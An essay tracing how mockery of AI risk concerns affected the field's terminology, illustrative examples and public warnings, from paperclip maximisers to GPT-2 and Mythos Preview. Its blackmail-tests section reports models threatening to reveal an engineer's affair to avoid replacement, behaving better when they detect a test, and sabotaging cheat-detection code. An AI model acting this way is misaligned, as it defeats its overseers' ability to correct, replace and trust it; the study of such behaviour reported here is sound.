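Newspapers picked up "doomer", usually in quotation marks. Emily Bender's list of press coverage, on the University of Washington faculty page *Media*, includes an Ars Technica headline from April 2024, "Feds appoint 'AI doomer' to run US AI safety institute". The headline referred to Paul Christiano, who had spoken of roughly even odds of disaster once AI reaches human level. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. The label covers both opinions, although they are very different and people who hold them may want different policies. A May 2026 headline in El País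 used "catastrophists" instead, alongside "accelerationists".

Some people who are called doomers accept the word cheerfully. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, a self-described doomer, started a show called *Doom Debates* in 2024. Others hate it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in a July 2025 interview that being called a doomer made him very angry. His father had died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later, and Amodei said he understood the benefits of faster progress as well as anyone. He also had a commercial reason to object, since the label makes someone who sells AI look like a hypocrite.

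### "Stochastic parrot"

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in the title of a March 2021 conference paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without any reference to meaning. The title ends with a picture of a parrot, but the rest of the paper is a sober discussion of the costs and biases of very large models.

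Google made the paper famous by trying to stop its publication. Gebru worked at Google, whose head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to Wikipedia's article *Stochastic parrot*. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google reveal who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google refused and told her it was accepting her resignation. Employees protested what they saw as censorship.

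*Stochastic Parrots* criticized language models and the companies that build them, and people began using its phrase against AI safety only later. If a chatbot is a parrot, it makes little sense to worry about it taking over the world. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The paper's four authors responded in a signed statement, calling it dangerous to distract people with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse while companies were already doing harm.

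The best-known reply to the phrase "stochastic parrot" came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Days after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022, he tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He was joking, but he was also defending the machine by suggesting that people may be doing little more than predicting the next word themselves. Bender objected to this argument in a *New York Magazine* profile headlined "You Are Not a Parrot", saying that people were devaluing themselves to match what a model could do.

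People kept using "stochastic parrot" after Altman's joke. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and Bender's list includes Italian, French and English headlines that use it. Education researchers interviewed Bender about its history in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), and in June 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* ran another interview in which Bender "sets the record straight" about what it meant. By then, sceptics were using the phrase as shorthand for what they believe about language models, and their opponents were using it for a belief they consider refuted.

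### "Criti-hype"

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay to mean criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Vinsel complained that some critics believe everything in a company's advertising about how powerful its product is, then present that power as frightening instead of hopeful. His main targets were academics and film-makers who covered social media and surveillance. Critics later made the same charge against people worried about extinction, especially after the pause letter, whose signatories they accused of giving AI companies free advertising.

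Vinsel has continued to make the complaint, mainly about his own colleagues. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which he scolds progressive academics for denouncing the harms of technology in public, then choosing to study whatever new gadget is in fashion before many people use it or suffer from it. That criticism would apply to many critics of AI hype as well as the people they mock. "Criti-hype" has remained mostly an academic term. People in AI safety have answered the accusation behind it, usually by saying that a danger can be real even if a company profits from talking about it, but they have not made much use of the word itself.

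### The argument behind TESCREAL

Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with Gebru about why companies want to build AGI. They kept having to list seven movements, and Torres joined the initials in roughly the order in which the movements appeared:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to remake the human body and mind.
- Extropians were the first organized transhumanists, in the late 1980s.
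- Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to push progress beyond human understanding.
- Cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through space.
- Rationalists and effective altruists are the communities described earlier.
- Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Newspapers were already using the acronym in 2023, a year before the journal *First Monday* published the paper.

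Torres admits that the word "TESCREAL" is "strange and clunky" but did not mean it as a joke. Torres told Truthdig's readers that if the ideology were not rising among powerful people, "we might chuckle at all of this, or just roll our eyes". SneerClub rearranged the acronym into "TREACLES", after the thick British syrup, which turned an accusation about eugenics into a joke. The anagram seems to have stayed on the forum.

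Gebru and Torres base part of their case on who belongs to these movements. Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and so was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make existential risk an academic subject. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded two organizations that study existential risk. Torres compares the movements to towns that have sprawled until nobody can find the borders between them.

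Gebru and Torres also trace transhumanism back to eugenics, which they divide into two waves, as Anuja Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the journal paper. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s with genetic engineering, which promised to improve people within a generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and link it to the first through people such as Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also find the old attitudes among living members of these movements. Bostrom once wrote in an email to the Extropians that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and in a published paper he listed among existential risks the possibility that less intellectually talented people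 would have more children. According to a former effective altruist, leaders of that movement tested a scheme that took points off members with an IQ below 120.

The rest of the argument concerns the movements' story about the future, in which a well-made AGI will end disease and death and fill the galaxies with happy minds, and a badly made one will kill everybody. Gebru and Torres call these two sides of the same coin. On their account, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen want much the same future but disagree about the odds of reaching it. Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes on its page for the paper (*The TESCREAL Bundle*) that companies use "the language of 'safety'" to avoid answering for the harm they already do.

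The paper also contains an argument that does not depend on this history, including the parts about Julian Huxley and Bostrom's email. Engineers make a system safe by deciding what it is for and testing whether it does that. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can design the right tests for it.

### The objections

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan grants that the concept explains what opponents in the AI debate both take for granted, which an outsider needs to know. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon be very strange, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both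 believe in voting.

Brennan's main objection is that Torres infers what everyone in a conversation believes from the premises behind it. Plenty of effective altruists have come to worry about AI without wanting to live forever or leave the planet. Torres's definitions make the problem worse. The Truthdig essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Four of the movements are versions of transhumanism, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so a person who belongs to one movement is quite likely to be linked to another. The looser definition therefore covers a great many people, and readers will still assume they meet the stricter one.

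The journal paper is more careful. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these views. But their weaker claim, that the ideologies "drive" the race, is harder to test. Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and nobody has shown how much slower the race would be if its leaders had never encountered Extropianism.

Brennan also disputes the charge that the bundle leads people to do terrible things. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years is better than giving an enormous number of people a barely noticeable irritation in the eye, and Bostrom's calculation that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than billions of present lives. Brennan answers that philosophers have always invented repugnant examples to test their principles, and that Torres gives little evidence of anyone acting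 on these. People who work on AI risk mostly think that catastrophe is likely and near. They expect the people they know to die, so they don't need a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of future people to justify their careers.

That is a good answer about motives, but Brennan overstates it by saying that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". How much a society should give up to avoid a ten percent chance of extinction depends partly on whether the people who would never be born count as a loss. Torres is also alarmed that Yudkowsky would let states enforce an AI treaty with military strikes, even against a nuclear power. Brennan replies that governments have run such risks for other reasons since 1945, and that Torres, who also favours a moratorium on AI research, has not explained how to enforce one without some threat of force. Brennan then criticizes Torres's opposition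 to economic growth at length, which is irrelevant to whether the bundle exists.

In June 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, whose own movement, transhumanism, is part of the bundle, called the theory a conspiracy theory. They pointed out that transhumanism has a left wing, to which they belong, and that the acronym erases it.

I think the eugenics argument most needs splitting up. Gebru and Torres have real evidence about Huxley, Bostrom and the fondness for IQ, and some of it should embarrass people in these movements. But a researcher who tests whether a model lies isn't necessarily carrying on Galton's work, since people can take up a problem without adopting its founders' opinions. The argument about a shared story of utopia and apocalypse has a different weakness. If the same worldview leads Andreessen to favor speeding up AI and Yudkowsky to favor stopping it, that worldview can't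 be what decides whether to speed up or stop, which is the decision everyone is arguing about.

### TESCREAL in scholarship

Academics began citing the paper as soon as it appeared, mostly in disputes about AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) lists Gebru, Torres and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among AGI's sceptics, and warns that such sceptics risk misjudging their target. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres for the narrower point that researchers dispute the motives and values behind claims about AGI. Neither citation implies agreement with their whole theory.

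By 2026 some scholars were treating it as settled history. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro use the paper to explain why AI safety researchers rarely study harm to Black people. They say the omission is no accident, given the field's roots in eugenics. They may be right that the omission matters, but a simpler explanation is that people who think everyone may die tend to neglect every smaller problem, whatever their intellectual ancestors believed about race.

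### Coining a replacement

Altman joked about the hostile word, and Andreessen went further in 2023 by putting "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, beside "cyberpunk activist". It is hard to shame people with a label they have adopted themselves. Amodei rejected the label applied to him. People can also respond by coining their own term, and by early 2023 Yudkowsky and others on Twitter were calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

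Yudkowsky wanted the deliberately ugly word "notkilleveryoneism" because companies had begun to say "AI safety" when they meant stopping a chatbot from swearing, and he wanted a name that nobody could stretch to cover that. His complaint was about people who used the field's existing names politely, though the word looks like a reply to mockery. It was never likely to be adopted by governments. It survives as a joke among people who already agree with the idea behind it, and in the name of a popular Twitter account that posts memes about AI risk.

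Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered a more diplomatic reply that November. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, among other things, and argued for speeding up the technologies that protect people. His term owes something to the name-calling, since he borrowed the accelerationists' suffix to avoid choosing between "e/acc" and "decel".

### Did mockery rename the field?

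Yudkowsky's original name for the subject was "Friendly AI", which he was using by 2001. He capitalized "Friendly" because he meant a machine whose goals are good for humanity, not one with a pleasant manner. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned the name in the 2009 edition of their standard AI textbook, which suggests that academics could use it seriously and that ridicule had not driven it out of use, even though it sounds childish.

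Russell supplied much of the term that replaced "Friendly AI". In 2014 he began to write about "value alignment", the problem of getting a machine to want what people want, and MIRI used "aligning" in the title of its research agenda the same year. By 2016 Yudkowsky was lecturing at Stanford on "the AI alignment problem". RationalWiki had been making fun of LessWrong since 2010, early enough for ridicule to have been a cause, but the arrival of a famous professor with a better term explains the change more directly. MIRI wanted academics to work on its problem, and "alignment" describes that problem better than "Friendly", which describes only the hoped-for result.

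The Singularity Institute became MIRI in January 2013, a month after it sold its old name and its annual conference to Singularity University, an unrelated organization. The old name was easy to mock, and the mockery was well under way by then, but the timing alone doesn't show that mockery caused the change.

"AI safety" spread after 2016, when Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined the subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" from badly designed systems, and used examples such as cleaning robots. Engineers could work on that without taking a position on whether AI might end the world. Respectability was clearly part of the appeal, and a wish to be respectable is partly a wish not to be laughed at, so ridicule may have helped the term spread without leaving any evidence. But any group hoping to recruit engineers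 would have had the same reason to choose a plain name.

The new name was so broad that people have argued over it ever since. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say that most researchers would accept a simple definition of AI safety as any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. They find that in practice researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophes and leave out bias, privacy and misinformation. They want researchers to follow the simple definition, partly because what counts as AI safety affects who gets funding and who is invited to advise governments. Yudkowsky thought that companies had taken the word from people who worry about extinction, while Gebru and Torres think that those people took it from everybody else.

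The latest change came from governments. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Contempt played some part in the atmosphere. Three days before the British announcement, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". But Britain also wanted a good relationship with Washington, economic growth and an institute that could work closely with its security services, and any of these would have been reason enough. The change did not hurt the people the mockers call doomers, because it kept the most catastrophic risks and dropped the subjects that Gebru's side cares about.

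### What anyone has counted

Silva and Oduro provide the largest count of research. They had language models sort 69,290 papers, accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (nearly 1,300) and overtook ethics papers. Ridicule did not stop researchers from joining the field, whatever it did to the field's reputation.

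But these counts are of subjects, and a paper could qualify without using the term "AI safety". The definitions also affect the results. Each paper could have only one main category, and the instructions put discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. Silva and Oduro report that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none makes it central. Some of that gap is real, but a paper mainly about racial discrimination would have been classified under ethics by definition.

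In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied public debate about AI by analysing millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and interviewing 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three main debates they identify is whether to slow AI down or speed it up; the others are how to build AI and whether it has something like a mind. Their software groups texts by topic, so it doesn't measure name-calling within a debate. An article that calls someone a doomer can land in the same group as one that calls the same person a safety researcher.

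Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of "doomer", "decel", "criti-hype" or "TESCREAL" over time. The headlines and citations show that people still use most of these words, but not whether they use them more than in 2023, or how often the people the words describe have adopted them.

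## Did ridicule change which examples and warnings the field puts forward?

People who warn about advanced AI mostly describe something that has not happened, so they depend on examples. The most famous is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which uses up the world to do it. Both outsiders and people in AI safety have laughed at it for years.

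### What the paperclips were for

Nick Bostrom published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He was arguing against imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person, who would have human motives and might resent being a servant. He wrote that its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing paperclips, and that it would resist anyone who tried to change this goal. Later in the paper, he described how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, leading it to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

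*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports that Bostrom wanted to correct ideas people had picked up from films and novels. So the example that critics now cite as science fiction began as an attempt to move away from science fiction.

The paperclip example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky defended the thesis in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). He argued that if a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made, people would find clever ways to make enormous numbers of them, and would remember to grow food and do research in the meantime. A machine whose final goal was to make paperclips could plan just as well.

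Yudkowsky thought that listeners resisted the idea of a powerful AI that makes paperclips for two opposite reasons. Some respect intelligence and can't see why a smart machine would do something so pointless. Others think of computers as lifeless things that follow orders, so they can easily imagine one making paperclips forever but not one becoming powerful. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had told Harris that if an AI made too many paperclips he would unplug it or shoot it. Both groups find the example funny, the first because of the machine's goal and the second because of its power.

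### How the paperclips became a joke

In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), the interviewer has to add "It's not a joke" after describing Bostrom's explanation of how machines could destroy humanity by making too many paperclips.

Three years later Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Games Center, made a friendly joke of it. He built a browser game in which the player is the AI, because he thought that "would be so funny". Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. Lantz had read Bostrom's book and spent time on LessWrong, and he thought an addictive game showed people how it felt to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Yudkowsky, who spent some hours playing an early version, praised it for having the AI hide its weapons until it was sure to win, instead of fighting a long war as it would in a film.

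People in the field kept making the paperclip joke themselves. LessWrong users wrote posts in the voice of a paperclip maximiser, and one described a Halloween costume. According to TechStory, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, an Anthropic employee sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo to the rival company's office to suggest that it was careless about safety.

Pinker's use of the example is less friendly. In *Enlightenment Now* he objected that such stories need people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. A year later, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) defended the book against an article by Émile Torres, who went on to co-write the TESCREAL paper. Pinker called the threat "completely hypothetical". The two disagreed about whether Stuart Russell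 belonged on Pinker's list of experts who dismissed it. Torres pointed out that Russell had expressed worry in an article about badly designed machines, including the paperclip kind, and Pinker replied that the same article gave "reasons for optimism".

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and apologized for any offence, but stood by the claim that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous". The first scenario he named was the paperclip maximiser "that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

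It is a little unfair of Pinker to start with the paperclips, since Bostrom made them up to illustrate a principle, nobody was forecasting them, and by 2026 there were plenty of more realistic scenarios to choose from. But people in AI safety had spent more than a decade making the example famous, so they have little reason to complain when a critic starts with it.

### From paperclips to squiggles

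Yudkowsky told Harris that the paperclip example had become "a little bit distorted" as people passed it on. In the popular version, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make paperclips, and the AI takes over the universe. He called that sort of story a Hollywood plot, in which somebody has to be stupid, and said nobody at Google was "dumb enough" to give an AI such an order. He worried instead that developers would try to give a machine a sensible goal and fail, because they don't know how to control which goal it ends up with. Its goal might then be effectively random, such as making a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip.

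Researchers now call the first kind of mistake, in which people specify the wrong goal, a failure of outer alignment. The second, in which they specify a good goal but the machine learns a different one, is a failure of inner alignment. The difference matters to Pinker's objection because even an intelligent designer can make the second kind of mistake if they can't yet see which goal a machine has learned.

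By April 2023 LessWrong's wiki had renamed its entry on the paperclip maximizer. According to a historical note in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the name changed because many readers thought the AI had been told to make paperclips and so learned the wrong lesson. The note doesn't mention ridicule, which could still have contributed, since people had been laughing at the paperclips for years. But "squiggle" is an unlikely choice for anyone trying to avoid laughter, and Yudkowsky was already correcting the same misreading when *Wired* called him about the game in 2017.

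The note is less convincing about who misread whom. Bostrom's published version, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, is closer to the popular story than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's earliest known mention of paperclips is in a message from March 2003, a few months before Bostrom's paper appeared, and he doesn't explain them there. He remembers an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. The two may have used the same object to teach different lessons, and the public may have learned Bostrom's. Some LessWrong users objected to the new name for that reason.

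Misreading and mockery also reinforce each other. The version with a foolish factory owner is funnier and easier to dismiss, so people who retell the story as a joke will tend to pick it. The new name, which replaces "paperclip" with "squiggle", has done little to stop them. Pinker has never had a reason to use it, and LessWrong users were still addressing posts to the "Paperclip Maximizer" in 2025.

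### Away from the Terminator

Newspapers also annoyed people in AI safety by illustrating stories about AI for years with stills from the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to exterminate humanity. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he gives interviews only if the interviewer first promises to leave the Terminator out of the illustrations. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on every side of the argument were tired of the pictures.

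People on other sides of the debate also disliked the Terminator pictures in AI coverage. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and thinks fears of a takeover are silly, recalled in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* that the picture used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent". He was glad to see fewer, because he thinks a killer robot makes harmless research look sinister. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson told the BBC's *Why Terminator* that she skipped over the pictures as she would an advert. Russell objects because the films are about machines that hate people, whereas he worries about machines that competently pursue the wrong goal.

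The pictures made warnings look silly, but most editors who chose them probably wanted to attract readers rather than mock the warnings. Russell himself had no objection to a frightening film as long as it showed a danger he believed in. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters.

In January 2015 the same institute brought leading AI researchers together with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk in San Juan. The organizers kept reporters out and forbade anyone to repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says this was to allow "candid and constructive discussions". Researchers can speak more candidly when no reporter is there to quote them beneath a picture of a robot, but many private meetings on subjects nobody laughs at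 follow the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't show that the organizers feared ridicule.

The programme shows how the organizers wanted people to approach the subject. It opened with talks on law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI, and included a session on who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. They asked Sunday morning's speakers to leave aside whether machines would have goals, and kept that question for a late-afternoon session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

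The next year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, provided ordinary examples. Its main example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess with something it can't see through. It might also try pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens. Like the paperclip maximiser, the robot that hides the mess does very well on its own measure and badly on everybody else's, but an engineer can build such a robot and try to fix the fault.

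In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues explained that they avoided extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal, because these could make the discussion too speculative and imprecise, and they cited critics who had said so. I think this is the best evidence that outsiders changed the field's examples, and it suggests that sober critics had more influence than mockers.

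Amodei was still worried about superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed strategy with Yudkowsky. Alexander also quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei praised Paul Christiano, his co-author on the paper, for helping people to think clearly about the problem and "tie it to current AI". Current AI was also providing more real examples of the problem. In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. With examples like this, researchers would have needed fewer hypothetical ones even if nobody had mocked the paperclip scenario.

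Not everybody made the change. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### GPT-2: "Should we stop making babies then?"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and said it would not release the full version. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, OpenAI feared that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The decision surprised many AI researchers, who usually shared their models. *Wired* called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" in its headline, and most other outlets ran some version of the story.

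The jokes started the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* reprints a tweet to Clark, who handled OpenAI's policy work: "might as well call yourselves AIGatekeeper or something". It also reprints a tweet from LeCun, marked as trolling, which said that every new human could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" Zeus News lists two more academics, Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, among those who "got in some comedic jabs".

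Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI in earnest of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language mostly agreed with her. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued at length for releasing it.

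LeCun's joke implies that the world already has plenty of liars, but OpenAI was worried about volume, because a model can keep producing lies without the wages or sleep a human liar needs. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, defended the decision in a discussion covered by VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Their claim was much weaker than "too dangerous" and much harder to ridicule. They said only that they weren't highly confident the good uses would outnumber the bad, and that OpenAI had considered giving access to vetted researchers.

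OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version in February and following with larger ones in May and August. Two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI released its own full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The critics may have hurried this along, but OpenAI had already promised on the day of the announcement, before anyone had made a joke, to discuss the strategy again in six months. CSET's contributor called the argument over what researchers should publish the year's most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance. Ridicule did not stop companies from holding models back, but it gave people a story to tell the next time one did.

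### Mythos Preview: the same joke, seven years later

The next time came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model was so good at breaking into software that it would give access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them fix their own systems first.

Within a day, surprisetalk (2026), a user of the technology forum Hacker News, reposted *Slate*'s seven-year-old article on GPT-2 under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. If the post was about Mythos, its point was clear without comment. The first reply asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments" and called the years of hype both funny and tiresome. The commenter also mentioned loving OpenAI's coding tool.

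The comparison was better than the people making it may have known, because some of the people who had raised the alarm over GPT-2 were also raising this one. It was reasonable to trust them a little less. Amodei and Clark had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Askell had joined them. Alexander writes that Amodei, while at OpenAI, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release.

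Other sceptics accused Anthropic of marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that it was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. In Alexander's summary of the general theory, the warnings are meant to suggest that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. He answers that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell. That is a good answer to the charge that they don't believe what they say, but sincere people exaggerate too, so it doesn't settle whether a particular model is as dangerous as its maker thinks.

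Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In June, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding a flaw in software and writing an attack that exploits it as separate skills, and reaches a different answer for each.

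To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that these sceptics had relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

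The evidence on how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws is mixed. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite human researcher. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better than the tools they already had.

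Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The mockers were wrong about exploits but may have been partly right about its ability to find flaws. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had made an alarmed video about Mythos days after the announcement. He was about as unsure, and put it at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

Critics made the same joke in both years, but in 2019 there was no good way to find out who was right, because nobody had a test for how much deception a text generator would add. It is easier to test whether a break-in works, so by June 2026 outsiders could say roughly how far ahead Mythos Preview was, and in what. Anthropic also gave access to chosen partners, much as Askell and Brundage had suggested for GPT-2. The memory of 2019 may have encouraged Anthropic to be more specific, but it had a simpler reason to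 give defenders access first, since fixing software takes time.

### The blackmail tests

Critics also complain that AI companies stage the bad behaviour they warn about. The best-known case comes from the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's abilities and faults.

Anthropic's researchers invented a company and made the model its assistant. They gave it emails implying that a new AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the new AI shared its values.

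The system card also states that the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it tended to plead with managers by email instead. In June, *Agentic Misalignment*, a fuller study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs.

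That month the blogger nostalgebraist, who writes knowledgeably about language models, ridiculed the original test in his essay *the void*. He treated the scenario as bad fiction. A language model learns by continuing text, so it can tell what kind of story it is in and supply the ending the author obviously wants. In July, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute made a sober case against this whole kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when scientists read far too much into a few striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and less talk of what models want.

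Lynch and colleagues had one piece of evidence against the theory that the model was only playing along with bad fiction. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model that was only playing along should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being tested, although what it wrote about its situation may also have been part of the act. Lynch and colleagues conceded that they had placed the incriminating facts side by side, which might have prompted the model to use them, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

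Defenders of staged tests can fairly compare them to crash tests, in which engineers drive cars into walls on purpose. Nobody treats a crash test as an estimate of how often people hit walls, and the 96 percent figure shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how often office software will blackmail anyone. But a crash test uses a real wall, and nostalgebraist's complaint is that the model could tell the scenario was fake.

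Later studies did change. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail but often recognized that it was being tested, and behaved unusually well when it did. The researchers saw this as an urgent reason to make their scenarios more realistic. When they suppressed the activity inside the model associated with recognizing a test, it behaved somewhat worse. In November another Anthropic team used programming tasks from the company's real training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. The experiment was still partly staged, because the team had first taught the models how to cheat.

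Most of the caveats came before the mockery, since the system card had already described how few choices the model had. The push for more realistic tests came afterwards and addresses the critics' complaint that the tests looked fake, but Anthropic's stated reason was that its models had begun to notice. Nostalgebraist had suggested that a model that saw through a test would play the villain, but Anthropic found nearly the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it saw through a test, so a test that looks fake may hide bad behaviour. By 2026, companies had also begun to disclose unscripted cases of AI agents getting out of their test environments.

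## Did fear of looking ridiculous keep people quiet?

People who keep a worry to themselves leave no record of it, so their silence is harder to trace to ridicule than a renamed wiki entry or a redesigned test. Yudkowsky still thinks the effect was large. He says people who heard the case for worrying about AI did nothing because they were afraid of looking foolish, and they mistook this fear for doubt about the argument.

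### The smoke-filled room

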